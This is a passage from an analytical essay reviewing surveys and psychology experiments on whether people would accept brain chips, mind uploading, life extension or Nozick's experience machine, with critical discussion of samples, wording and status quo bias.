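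Interest is low even for some medical uses. Among the British participants, 11% would consider an implant for depression and 9% for anxiety, slightly fewer than would consider one for enhancement. People seem to weigh the operation against how badly they would need the implant, and paralysis is a case of extreme need.

Support for implants also depends on how large the improvement is. In 2016, Pew Research Center asked whether implants with different effects would be an appropriate use of technology or would take it too far. Of the respondents, 47% called an implant appropriate if it kept people at their own best level, 39% if it made them much better than their best, and 30% if it took them far above any human to date. Musk's argument for merger requires at least the last of these improvements, since a person would have to keep up with a superintelligence.

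People find brain implants more acceptable when they can control or reverse the effects. In 2021, 59% said that being able to turn the effects on and off would make brain chips more acceptable, 31% said it would make no difference and 9% said it would make them less acceptable. Avoiding surgery would make the chips more acceptable to 53%. In 2016, 51% said that irreversible effects would make an implant less acceptable. Leaving biological life is permanent by definition, so it lacks the on/off control that reassures people most.

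Someone who strongly opposes implants but would oppose them a little less if they could be switched off counts toward Pew's 59%, even if they have no intention of getting one. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported that six in ten Americans "would consider" a chip they could switch off, but Pew had not asked whether they would consider one.

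Many Americans also doubt that the devices would be safe or do them much good. Pew Research Center found that 83% wanted the chips tested to a higher standard than existing medical devices, and about half expected hacking and unwanted brain changes to happen "a lot" if the chips became widespread. Most (62%) thought the chips would make people more productive at work, but only 24% thought they would improve people's decisions. Proof of safety might therefore persuade some people who would refuse an implant, but probably not those who object on principle.

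Many of the objections on principle are religious. Among highly religious Americans in 2021, 81% thought that brain chips meddled with nature and crossed a line, compared with half of those with low religious commitment. In the 2016 survey, 58% of atheists said they would want the implant for themselves, compared with 19% of white evangelical Protestants. Of the respondents who considered the implant morally unacceptable, 21% said it would change God's plan, and some of them cited the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation. Another 17% feared sinister uses, such as powerful people hacking the devices to control those who had them.

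Men view brain implants more favourably than women do. In 2021, 20% of men and 6% of women thought widespread use would be good for society. Age made little difference to whether people wanted a chip after Pew controlled for religious commitment, education and gender. Younger generations replacing older ones would therefore not by itself make implants popular, but a decline in religious commitment might.

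Many people who don't want an implant still expect other people to get one. Pew Research Center's *Americans wary of using chip implants to boost brain power* (2016) found that 54% expected computer chips to be routinely embedded in human bodies in the future. In 2021, 60% thought that if brain chips became widespread, most people would feel pressure to have one, and 57% thought the chips would widen the gap between rich and poor. Such pressure could lead people to get implants they would rather not have, but these answers are only predictions about an imagined society, and Pew did not ask whether respondents themselves would give in.

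### Differences between countries

In February 2024, shortly after Neuralink's first human implant, YouGov asked adults in 17 markets whether they would consider getting a brain chip implant if the technology became commercially available. Twenty percent said they would consider it (25% of men and 15% of women).

| Market | Would consider a brain chip |
|---|---|
| India (urban sample) | 38% |
| Indonesia (online sample) | 35% |
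| United Arab Emirates | 35% |
| Italy | 20% |
| Poland | 20% |
| United States | 11% |
| Great Britain | 11% |

The gap between India and the United States is large, but it partly reflects who answered. City dwellers are not typical of India, where most people live in the countryside, and Indonesians who use the internet may be more comfortable with technology than those who don't. The United Arab Emirates had a nationally representative sample and a similar result, so the samples probably do not explain all of the difference between countries. Even there, only about a third would consider a chip. Hong Kong and Singapore are rich and technologically advanced, yet 65% in each would not consider one.

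YouGov's American figure is lower than either of Pew's, even though agreeing to "consider" something is a weaker commitment than wanting it. Pew described a specific benefit to its respondents, while the question YouGov presents was only about getting a chip. A chip with no stated use may attract mainly people who like the idea for its own sake.

Comparing YouGov's results with the European survey from the same year shows that general optimism is a poor guide to personal choices. In Spain, 88% expected brain and cognitive enhancement to have a positive effect, the highest share in the EU, but 75% would not consider a chip. In the UK, 73% expected a positive effect and 79% would not consider a chip.

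### Banning enhanced humans and enhancing everyone

In the AIMS survey's 2023 supplement, 71% of Americans with an opinion supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, up from 63% and 65% in 2021. The supplement dealt mainly with the dangers of AI, which may have raised support for a ban on sentient AI by as much as eight points. A similar effect could account for most or all of the apparent rise in support for the other two bans.

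The survey did not define an AI-enhanced human or a hybrid. Presumably few respondents wanted to ban hearing aids that use AI, and many may have pictured cyborgs from films. Asking about a ban also presents the idea in the worst light, because it implies that there is something to ban. When Pew asked whether widespread use of brain chips would be good or bad, 56% said bad and nearly a third were unsure. In the German experiment, people supported and expected use by others somewhat more than they intended to use the device themselves (5.1 versus 4.6 on the seven-point scale). At least for a wearable device, many people apparently distinguish between using it themselves and allowing others to use it.

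People answer very differently when asked about the goal rather than the method. In *My hobby*, a blogger asked an informal sample of Americans about cognitive enhancement for all, and 42% were in favour, 19% were opposed and the rest were undecided. This result is so far from the AIMS figures that sampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

One possible reason is that "for all" removes the worry about inequality. But ruling out inequality barely changed the answers to the blogger's question about living forever, so this may not be the main reason. It seems more likely that people approve of sharper minds but are put off by chips and hybrids. Surgery is not the only deterrent, since some people evidently dislike the idea of remaking themselves even when it carries no risk. When the blogger asked about a cheap, painless and safe way to change one's physical appearance at will, only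 23% were in favour and 37% were opposed.

### What a fifth of the population would mean

The United States has roughly 265 million adults. If 20% of them want a brain chip, that is about 53 million people, more than the population of Spain. YouGov's 11% would be 29 million, and Pew's 2016 figure would be 85 million. The minority is large by any of these estimates, but its size is less consistent than the two 20% results suggest. One comes from Americans in 2021, and the other is an average across 17 markets, in which the American figure was about half as high.

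These numbers don't predict how many people would have the operation, because the questions didn't specify a price, a surgeon or a recovery time. When El-Osta and colleagues asked what would prevent people from getting an implant, about three quarters named the complexity and risk of the surgery, and two thirds named the cost. Many people who say yes to a free, hypothetical device would presumably decline the actual surgery, and healthy people can't yet buy such a device.

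The figures could also be too low, because people gave their answers in a society where almost nobody has an implant. Most of Pew's respondents predicted that people in general would feel pressure to get implants if they became common, and that pressure might change some of the answers. In a threshold model, a fifth of the population would be more than enough to start a chain of adoption, though not necessarily to keep it going. Willing people are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since they are more often men and less often religious, so some workplaces could have many of them and others hardly any. Programmers might feel pressure to get an implant years before nurses do, even if the national average never rose above 20%.

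## Surveys on mind uploading and living indefinitely

Destructive uploading would require people to give up their whole body, unlike a brain implant. Few researchers have surveyed the public about uploading, and most of them asked whether it is acceptable, not whether respondents would do it themselves. Pollsters have more often asked about living indefinitely, which is what uploading promises. That idea can be very popular, but support depends heavily on what else comes with it.

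### American opinion on uploading

The best national evidence comes from the 2023 AIMS supplement, in which Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 US adults two questions about uploading. For one question, respondents placed themselves on a scale between arguments for and against it. The arguments in favour were that uploaded people could use fewer resources, live longer without disease and become more intelligent. The arguments against were that they would no longer be truly human and might neglect the real world. For the other question, respondents said whether they supported humans "using advanced technology in the future to upload their minds into computers".

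*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 59% opposed uploading. It does not specify which question produced the figure or whether, like most AIMS percentages, it excludes people with no opinion. If it comes from the agree-or-disagree question and excludes them, 41% of people with an opinion supported uploading, because the answer scale had no midpoint. If, in addition, about 15% had no opinion, as on the 2021 questions about bans, roughly 50% of all adults opposed uploading and 35% supported it.

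This is less opposition than one might expect, given that 71% of people in the same survey wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans. Losing the whole body seems a bigger change than improving it, so it would be odd if Americans minded losing it less. Part of the reason may be that people tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, and agreeing meant opposing enhancement in the ban question but supporting uploading in the uploading question. This tendency appears elsewhere in the survey, where 71% supported regulation that slows AI development and 37% agreed with a statement opposing it, so some people must have agreed with both.

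Neither question asked whether people would upload themselves or mentioned that the procedure might kill the body. The answers are also three years old. Support for banning sentient AI has risen since then, and opposition to uploading may have risen too.

### Moral judgements of a man who uploads himself

Michael Laakasuo, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, has led most of the psychological work on uploading. He and his colleagues have people read a short story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace the nerve cells in his brain one by one and copy the brain's functions to a computer. Then the robots shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. The researchers chose this version, which derives from Moravec's imaginary operation, so that readers wouldn't have to think about two copies of the same man.

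Participants then rate the scientist's decision from 1 to 7 on nine items, including whether he acted in a morally correct way, whether his decision was appalling and whether he should be punished. The average measures moral approval, which differs from willingness to upload. Someone can think that free climbing is morally fine and still refuse to do it. In the story, the procedure is also certain to work and the scientist is certain to survive it. No real offer could guarantee survival while philosophers still dispute what survival requires.

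The first paper, *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), reported four studies with 952 participants in total. People condemned the scientist more if they were older, valued moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval, but the studies could not show whether the stories changed people's minds or attracted people who already liked such ideas. Religious participants were less approving in an American sample but not in a Finnish one.

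Laakasuo's team also tested whether approval came from a rational style of thinking, since many advocates of uploading belong to an online community devoted to rationality. People who described themselves as more rational condemned the scientist slightly less, but the link disappeared once the researchers took purity into account. This suggests that advocates may stand out more for feeling little disgust at uploading than for reasoning well about it.

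The 2018 paper also reports that people who fear death approve of uploading more. To the researchers' surprise, people who condemned suicide also approved more. Apparently these participants saw the scientist as escaping death, even though his body lay on the floor.

### Self-interest and belief in an afterlife

Two later papers report results from the same 1,007 people. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) studied personality, and *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) studied beliefs about death and the meaning of life. The 2023 paper states that its data came from the earlier data collection, so neither can independently confirm the other's results.

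The participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific. Their average age was about 38, and roughly 60% had a university degree. The table combines results from both papers. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Trait or belief | Correlation with approval of the scientist |
|---|---|
| Disgust at sexual matters | −0.32 |
| Willingness to harm one person to save several | 0.26 |
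| Sense that one's life matters | −0.19 |
| Machiavellianism (manipulative, calculating self-interest) | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness, within the normal range) | 0.15 |
| Sense that one's life makes sense | −0.09 |
| Sense of purpose | −0.08 |
| Disgust at germs and dirt | −0.08 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |

The 2021 paper drew attention because some AI safety researchers worry that callous people will be the first to upload themselves and will use their new abilities against everyone else. Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that their results support this concern, but the support is weak. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 means that about 56% of people with above-average Machiavellianism would also show above-average approval, compared with 44% of everyone else. Approving of a fictional scientist is also very different from planning to upload oneself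 to gain power over others.

The link between Machiavellianism and approval is also tentative. Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people higher in psychopathy would be more approving. That link did not hold when they refined their model, so they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, which fit better. They correctly call this analysis exploratory in the main text, but in the abstract they credit the result to a "pre-registered structural equation model", which makes it sound as if they had predicted it. Another team would need to find the same link in new participants before anyone could rely on it.

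The 2023 paper divided participants by what they thought happens after death. Average approval of the scientist was 4.58 among the 298 people who believed the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among the 369 who were uncertain, and 3.91 among the 340 who believed in some kind of afterlife. The differences are too large to be chance, but all three averages are close to neutral, the middle of the scale.

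The researchers measured the sense that one's life matters with statements such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". The more people agreed, the less they approved of the scientist, whatever they believed about an afterlife. They may have expected to leave a legacy and so had less need of a technological one. Or they may have regarded the human body as special and disliked seeing someone discard it.

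Believers in an afterlife may not need uploading, but that doesn't readily explain why they would think it wrong. The 2023 paper notes that people with good eyesight don't condemn those who wear glasses. The researchers suggest that religious people may see the scientist's act as a kind of suicide, or as usurping God's right to decide when a life ends. The 2018 results are evidence against the first explanation, because people who condemned suicide were more approving of uploading. The second fits better with comments from some opponents, such as a participant in a later study who wrote that "we should not try to be God".

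### If the body were dying

Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) came closer to asking people what they would do. For *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, they built a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters through video clips. Nathan, from the television comedy *Upload*, dies after a car accident at 27 and lives on as an avatar in a luxurious virtual resort. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, has his brain scanned in 2015 and wakes up in 2104, in an underwater facility on a ruined Earth. The researchers recruited 128 people, mainly through Prolific, who spent an average of 71 minutes watching the clips and answering questions.

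Thirty-eight percent of respondents said they would upload if their body were dying. Many others were unsure, and fewer than half refused outright. In Thornton's 2020 online survey of 82 people, just over a quarter were willing, and almost twice as many were not. Thornton and colleagues conclude that people have become more favourable to uploading, and suggest that they may be growing more accepting of technology's role in their lives.

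The comparison can't support that conclusion. With groups this small, the increase in willingness falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two surveys also used different people and different methods, and only the later participants had watched an hour of video featuring two likeable uploaded men. The researchers acknowledge that the videos may have influenced the answers and that they couldn't afford a control group. The 38% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, not counting any bias from how participants were chosen.

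The benefits participants hoped for may be more informative than the number who said yes. Thornton and colleagues asked them to rank the three most appealing of 13 benefits, and gave three points for first place, two for second and one for third. "Being there for loved ones after death" scored highest, with 165 points, followed by greater happiness with 98 and freedom from physical pain with 81. Better cognitive abilities received 32. Musk and Altman want people to merge with AI to keep up with it, but that reason had little appeal for these participants.

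Existing as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular form of uploaded life among respondents, which resembles people's reluctance to enter the "experience machine", an imaginary device that provides a perfect simulated life. Just over half wanted a physical body, but few liked the idea of a robotic one. Most would be troubled by no longer being strictly human, although a majority still thought an uploaded life would be worth living. Of the possible drawbacks, they worried most about mental abuse or torture, which an uploaded person might be unable to escape, even by dying.

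### Would a healthy person make the same choice?

Whether someone's body is dying greatly affects the decision to upload. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an upload would be them, and would value a digital year as much as a biological one. If they have a month to live, they would be giving up that month for a 30% chance of many more years. A healthy 40-year-old would be giving up perhaps 40 years for the same chance. The 40-year-old could instead wait and upload in old age, keeping both the 40 years and the chance, so even an enthusiast would have a good reason to put it off.

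The desire to be with loved ones also gives dying people more reason to upload than healthy people. A dying mother might upload to stay in touch with her children, but a healthy mother already has them around her and would be leaving the world they live in. She would have more reason to upload if most of her family had already done so. Waiting would also be risky if she feared a sudden death, or dementia that would damage her brain before anyone could scan it. Among healthy people without these reasons, the share who would upload is probably well below Thornton's 38%.

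Even if people uploaded only at the end of life, the uploaded population could become large. About three million people die in the United States each year. If 38% of them uploaded first, more than a million people would upload each year, though sudden deaths and dementia would reduce the number. The living population would remain biological, but within a few decades tens of millions of Americans would have uploaded relatives.

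Thornton's participants were also predicting how they would feel if they were dying, and few of them can have been in that situation. People who are dying might do almost anything for more time, or they might have come to accept death, as one participant already had ("There is a charm in becoming compost").

### How the choice of participants affects the results

Both research groups relied on Prolific, whose volunteers differ from the public. Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users and a national sample gave significantly different answers to 82% of the AIMS items. The Prolific users were more liberal, and 36% of them were not religious, compared with 22% of the national sample. They also read and watched more about AI, including fiction. In Laakasuo's studies, conservatives and religious people tended to approve of uploading less, and science fiction fans more, so these differences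 would make Prolific volunteers look more favourable to uploading than the public.

One difference may work the other way. Prolific users attributed less of a mind to AI than the national sample did, and someone who doubts that a machine can feel anything may well regard uploading as death. But this probably doesn't fully offset the other differences.

Laakasuo's 1,007 participants were even less typical than the Prolific users in the AIMS comparison, since 65% were atheists or agnostics. Their average approval was about 4.2, and it would have been about 4.0 if 80% had believed in an afterlife and the rest had split evenly between disbelief and uncertainty. The small share of religious participants therefore seems to have raised approval only slightly. However, strongly religious people might disapprove more than the believers in this sample, some of whom believed only that the mind survives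 in some unknown way.

In the AIMS comparison, support for a ban on sentient AI was nine points lower on Prolific than in the national sample. As a rough guide, if Prolific overstates willingness to upload by as much, Thornton's 38% would fall to about 29%. This bias is less of a problem for the correlations in Laakasuo's papers, because they compare participants with one another. Disgust may well predict disapproval in the wider public too, even if the public disapproves more overall.

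### Polls on living much longer

*My hobby* reports the most favourable result for living forever, from a poll its blogger commissioned in early 2025. Of the Americans polled, 66% said they would choose to live forever if they could stay young and perfectly healthy, and could change their mind at any time if they got bored. Another 14% said no and 20% were not sure. The blogger, who is keen to avoid dying, had expected the idea to be deeply unpopular.

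Other surveys found less enthusiasm for less attractive offers. Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill* describes a survey of about 900 adults on a pill that would let them live forever at their current age. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, published by an advocacy site, reports a YouGov survey of about 1,200 people, who were not promised good health. In Britain, Theos' *Science & Religion* (2022) analysed YouGov data on "scientific immortality". The blogger also asked about cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

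| What respondents considered | Source | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health and youth, free to change their mind | *My hobby* | 66% | 14% |
| A pill for living forever at their current age | Futurism | 33% | 42% |
| Cryonic preservation, with revival after a few decades and then eternal life | *My hobby* | 27% | 46% |
| Living forever, with no promise of health | *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension* | 19% | 65% |
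| "Scientific immortality" | Theos | 19% | 60% |

The 65% consists of 42% who wanted to live longer than normal but not forever, and 23% who wanted no more than a normal lifespan. Most people in that survey therefore wanted extra years, but only a minority wanted an unlimited number. Similarly, 41% of Thornton's participants preferred a fixed extension of their own choosing, over a third preferred immortality, and about a quarter wanted neither. Several feared boredom or loneliness, and one compared immortality to serving a life sentence. The blogger promised that people could change their mind, which removes the fear of being trapped in an endless life and may account for some of the 66%.

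Good health seems to matter even more. Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025) found that 77% of 755 registered voters took "longevity" to mean living for a long time in good health, while 14% took it to mean simply living for a long time. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 61% would pause their biological age if they could, but 64% would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline.

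Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* reports a 2013 survey of Americans about treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. It found that 56% would not want the treatments, but 68% thought most other people would. If respondents described their own wishes accurately, most of them were wrong about what others wanted. This mistake could matter in a threshold model, since people who join because they expect others to join may start a trend that few of them wanted. Age made only a modest difference, with 42% of adults under 50 and 34% of older adults wanting the treatments. Two thirds of respondents expected that only the wealthy would get them.

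### Wanting the benefit but not the means

The blogger's two results seem to conflict, since two thirds of Americans would like to live forever but only 27% favour cryonics, the one existing procedure that offers dying people any hope of doing so. Cryonics organisations have preserved only several hundred people and signed up a few thousand more.

People may doubt that cryonics works, since nobody has ever revived a preserved person. But Unpublished's *Doctors say there is a 25% chance a frozen brain or body* (2026) reports a surprisingly high estimate from an October 2025 survey of 334 US physicians. A 25% chance would be worth taking for someone who wants to live and is about to die anyway. The blogger's question also told respondents to imagine that revival would succeed, though some may have ignored that instruction, as people often do with hypothetical questions.

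Cryonics also separates people from their families, at least for a few decades. One respondent who wanted to live forever hoped to watch grandchildren grow up, and another looked forward to never losing a loved one. Someone revived long after death may have missed their grandchildren's childhood and lost most of their friends. Uploading might be more attractive in this respect, because an uploaded person could in principle talk to their family the next day.

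Disgust probably plays a part too. The blogger's question about eternal youth involves no corpse, while cryonics and destructive uploading require people to picture what happens to their dead body. Laakasuo's results make this explanation plausible for uploading, because sexual disgust predicted disapproval better than anything else in the table of correlations. But those studies measured how easily people feel disgust in general, not whether the story disgusted them.

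The wording of the questions may also exaggerate the conflict. A commenter on *My hobby* suggested that living forever was popular because the poll asked "would you", whereas other questions asked whether a change would be good for the world. People might like to be much smarter or better looking themselves without wanting everyone else to be. If so, the AIMS question about supporting "humans" who upload could underestimate people's interest in uploading themselves. But the difference in wording can't easily explain the cryonics result, because the blogger describes it as the share of people in favour of being preserved.

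A dislike of particular methods can't be the whole explanation, because a pill is about as simple as a method can be, and only a third of respondents would take it. The pill would have kept them at their current age, and more would have considered it if they were younger. The pill and the blogger's offer differed in what they promised as well as in method. None of these polls changed only the method, so they can't separate the two effects.

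The 66% also comes from a question that didn't ask people to give anything up. When National Geographic asked about a specific sacrifice, only a third of respondents said they would give up alcohol forever in return for ten more healthy years. People who would refuse that trade are unlikely to give up their bodies for a longer life while they are still healthy.

Some objections to uploading could weaken quickly if the technology worked. The first uploaded people could describe their new lives, and their relatives could judge whether they seemed like the same people. Cryonics, by contrast, has had no successes and may have none for decades. Successful uploads might reassure people who doubt that the procedure works or who fear losing their families, but they would do little to persuade those who believe that God decides when a life should end.

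## Experiments on trading real life for a simulated one

People may dislike the idea of uploading because they fear dying in the procedure or because they don't want a life that isn't real. Robert Nozick's famous thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (1974) isolates the second objection. He imagined a device that gives people any experience they want. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, unaware of the tank, and believes that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they come out briefly to choose their next experiences from a large library. Others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them.

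Nozick expected people to refuse, and he took this to show that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. They want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. If Nozick was right, then hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it, is false.

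In a 1989 version of the experience machine, Nozick made the choice to plug in permanent and had trustworthy aliens run the machines. He objected to spending a whole life there, but not to a short stay, which might be pleasant or even teach the user something.

For decades most philosophers assumed that people would refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave the 1974 story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) refused. But many gave reasons that had little to do with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would not work properly. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing.

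### Starting inside the machine

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also choose reality when they are already in the machine and can leave. Felipe de Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. In the story he gave them, a stranger comes to the door, says that the student's whole life so far has been a simulation, and offers to unplug them. About 24 students received each version of the story, and the versions differed in what the stranger said about the student's real life.

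| What students learned about their real life | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| It is not at all like the life they have known | 59% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The Chronicle of Higher Education reported three of these results, and Weijers gives the 59% figure. De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real, and that this status quo bias also explains why Nozick's readers refuse the experience machine. He also points to risk aversion in a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

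With 24 students, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so only the prison version clearly differs from the others. It is more important that about half of these students would stay in a machine, while 84% of Weijers's students would not enter one. The students and the stories were different, but the gap is large.

The students may also have wanted to stay because leaving the simulation meant losing their friends, families and homes. The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that wanting to keep them is perfectly rational. Smith tested a similar story on a more varied group from two countries, emphasising that leaving would mean starting life anew, and 71% chose to stay. Smith also tested a version in which the same people and places would also exist in reality. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have significantly exaggerated the apparent status quo bias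 in de Brigard's results, but thinks some bias would remain.

An earlier reversed story by Weijers has the same problem. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013), a philosopher at a conference learns that their life is simulated and visits reality. Reality is slightly duller than the simulation, and nearly all their friends and relatives either don't exist there or are in machines of their own. Someone who chooses to go back to the machine may do so to be with friends and relatives.

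### Removing the distractions

To reduce these problems, Weijers wrote a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best experiences were in the machine. He must choose one permanently, and won't remember choosing. Students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and assuming that the machine worked perfectly. Of 77 students, 55% chose the machine.

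Boris's story differs from Nozick's in several ways, so Weijers also tested intermediate versions. The slides of *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) divide the 40-point difference between the two stories into three parts:

- Removing distractions, such as doubts about the machine, accounted for 16 points.
- Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for 12 points.
- Dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality accounted for 12 points.

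Only the last change, giving the stranger a divided past, deals directly with the starting point, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken a person's attachment to their own present life. The divided past had an inconsistent effect. In a 2011 group, 60% chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past and 48% for a stranger without one, but in the 2012 group the change seems to have made almost no difference. Status quo bias probably influences people's answers, but these results don't show that it fully explains them.

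Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris would be so much happier in the machine that even someone who values both reality and pleasure could choose it for him. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Seventy-three of them (90%) chose the real life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism seems too harsh. Indifferent people should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 explained their choice by saying that it made no difference. But the study doesn't measure how strongly people prefer reality, because choosing it meant no loss for Boris. Together, the two versions suggest that most people prefer a real life to an equally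 happy simulated one, but that about half would give up reality for a much more enjoyable life, at least when choosing for someone else.

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested whether the machinery puts people off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% of their participants accepted a short version of Nozick's offer, but 53% accepted when a pill provided the pleasant experiences. A pill is more familiar than a tank and electrodes, which may explain some of the increase. It also leaves people in the real world and changes only how they feel. Participants may equally have wanted more pleasure without leaving the world, so the result can't show that people would accept a simulated life if it came in a more convenient form.

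### The reversal test

De Brigard's reversed story resembles a general method for detecting status quo bias that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord describe in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They count a preference for the status quo as a bias only when it is irrational. One of their examples is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a more reliable supply than the other. About 60% of each group preferred their existing combination of price and reliability, and only about 6% preferred the other group's.

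Bostrom and Ord developed the test for arguments about enhancing human intelligence. If someone thinks raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would too. If they say yes, they are implying that the present level is about the best possible. It might be, but they need to explain why. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of their opinion.

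A similar test could work for uploading. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people with living bodies would refuse to upload, and that 60 out of 100 similar people who have always lived in digital form would refuse to move into a living body. If each person preferred the same kind of life wherever they started, only 20 of the digital people would refuse to move, because the other 80 would prefer bodies. The 40 additional refusals mean that at least 40 people in every 100 would stay wherever they began.

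The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the experience machine. In Weijers's study, 84% refused to enter. In the two versions of de Brigard's story with little detail about real life, 46% and 59% refused to leave. If the groups were comparable, between 30% and 43% of people would stay in whichever life they already had. The true share could be higher, because Nozick's machine offered unusual pleasure, and more people would presumably refuse one that offered an ordinary life.

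Someone who would stay put in both cases isn't necessarily irrational. They can't consistently think that a biological life is better than a digital one and also the reverse, but they may object to the move itself. Bostrom and Ord discuss several objections of this kind. The disruption may outweigh the benefits, which is one reason the United States has been reluctant to adopt the metric system. The change may also be too risky, or so large that it turns someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before. Bostrom and Ord think these objections fail against safe improvements in intelligence, partly because nobody thinks it is bad for children to grow up. All three are much stronger against destructive uploading, because the scan may fail, the patient leaves their family's world, and philosophers disagree about whether the patient survives.

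To account for the difficulty of changing, Bostrom and Ord tell a second story. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people use gene therapy to restore their intelligence. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so they will become more intelligent than ever if they do nothing. Few people would want to add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that they don't object to higher intelligence itself. It is hard to construct a similar story about uploading, because becoming digital requires people to act.

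Bostrom and Ord themselves say the test gives a less definite answer when the change is very large. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise. For uploading, the test can show that people should explain their refusal, but not that they are wrong to refuse.

The bias would also affect people after they had uploaded. The first uploaded people might honestly report that they were happy and didn't want to go back, but a year earlier many of them would probably have said that they were happy with their biological lives and didn't want to leave them. Their reports would be good evidence that digital life was bearable, but weaker evidence that it was better than biological life.

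### Contact with others and the chance to return

*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) reports two later surveys that measured how much people's answers depend on what their friends and relatives do. In both, US volunteers on Mechanical Turk considered a hypothetical offer of a permanent place in a personal machine, where they would meet improved copies of their favourite people but nobody real. In the first survey, 42% of the 140 participants thought accepting would be best for themselves. The second survey added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be contacted, and 68% of the 101 participants thought they should accept.

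The 26-point increase is striking because entering the machine would not reunite participants with their loved ones. Most still preferred a simulated world with copies of them to a real world without them. Uploading could be more attractive because people would join their actual relatives. But if uploaded relatives could still call home every evening, people who stayed behind would lose much less than Weijers's participants did and would have less reason to follow.

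In Weijers's first survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to agree to enter. Weijers warns that these results don't correct for the large number of traits tested, so some could be due to chance. Neither trait made a significant difference once everyone's family and friends had gone.

None of these experiments varied only the chance of coming back, so they can't show how much it matters. Most Americans told Pew that an on-off control would make brain chips more acceptable, which suggests that it matters a good deal. But a right to leave the experience machine would be of little use to someone who didn't know they were inside it. Nozick's breaks every two years solve this problem, but they also make users learn again and again that they have been in a machine, which some of Weijers's students disliked. An uploaded person could know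 that they had been uploaded and ask to leave at any time, but after a destructive scan they would have no living body to return to unless someone could build a new one.

### How far the results apply to uploading

Most of these experiments relied on students or online volunteers, and the results vary widely between groups. Among Weijers's students, 16% accepted Nozick's offer, compared with 42% of American volunteers given a similar one. The volunteers' offer also promised freedom from illness and disability, so the difference may be due to the offer as much as to the people. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people in a whole country would accept.

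The choices were also imaginary. *What we say and what we do* compared real and hypothetical versions of a moral choice in which people could keep money by letting someone else receive electric shocks, and found that they kept more when the choice was real. Deciding whether to enter a machine is very different, but the result shows that people can misjudge how they will act when something is at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that imaginary choices are better for studying what makes a life good, because people can think about them calmly. Even if that is right, it doesn't help predict how people would respond to a real offer.

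Many of the questions were also about what would be best for the person choosing, with instructions to ignore the effects on their family, which people would not do in real life. Some of those who refused the machine said that they had responsibilities to others, and a philosopher in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr replied, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The share who would enter the machine could therefore be well below the share who thought entering would be good for them.

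Finally, uploading need not involve any illusion. An uploaded novelist could write a real novel, publish it and argue with real readers. An accurate emulation of a brave or kind person would still be brave or kind, so Nozick's description of a blob would not fit. Only his complaint about living in a world that people have built would clearly apply, and mainly to uploads who stayed in a virtual world and ignored the one outside. People who reject the experience machine for Nozick's reasons might object much less to this kind of uploading.

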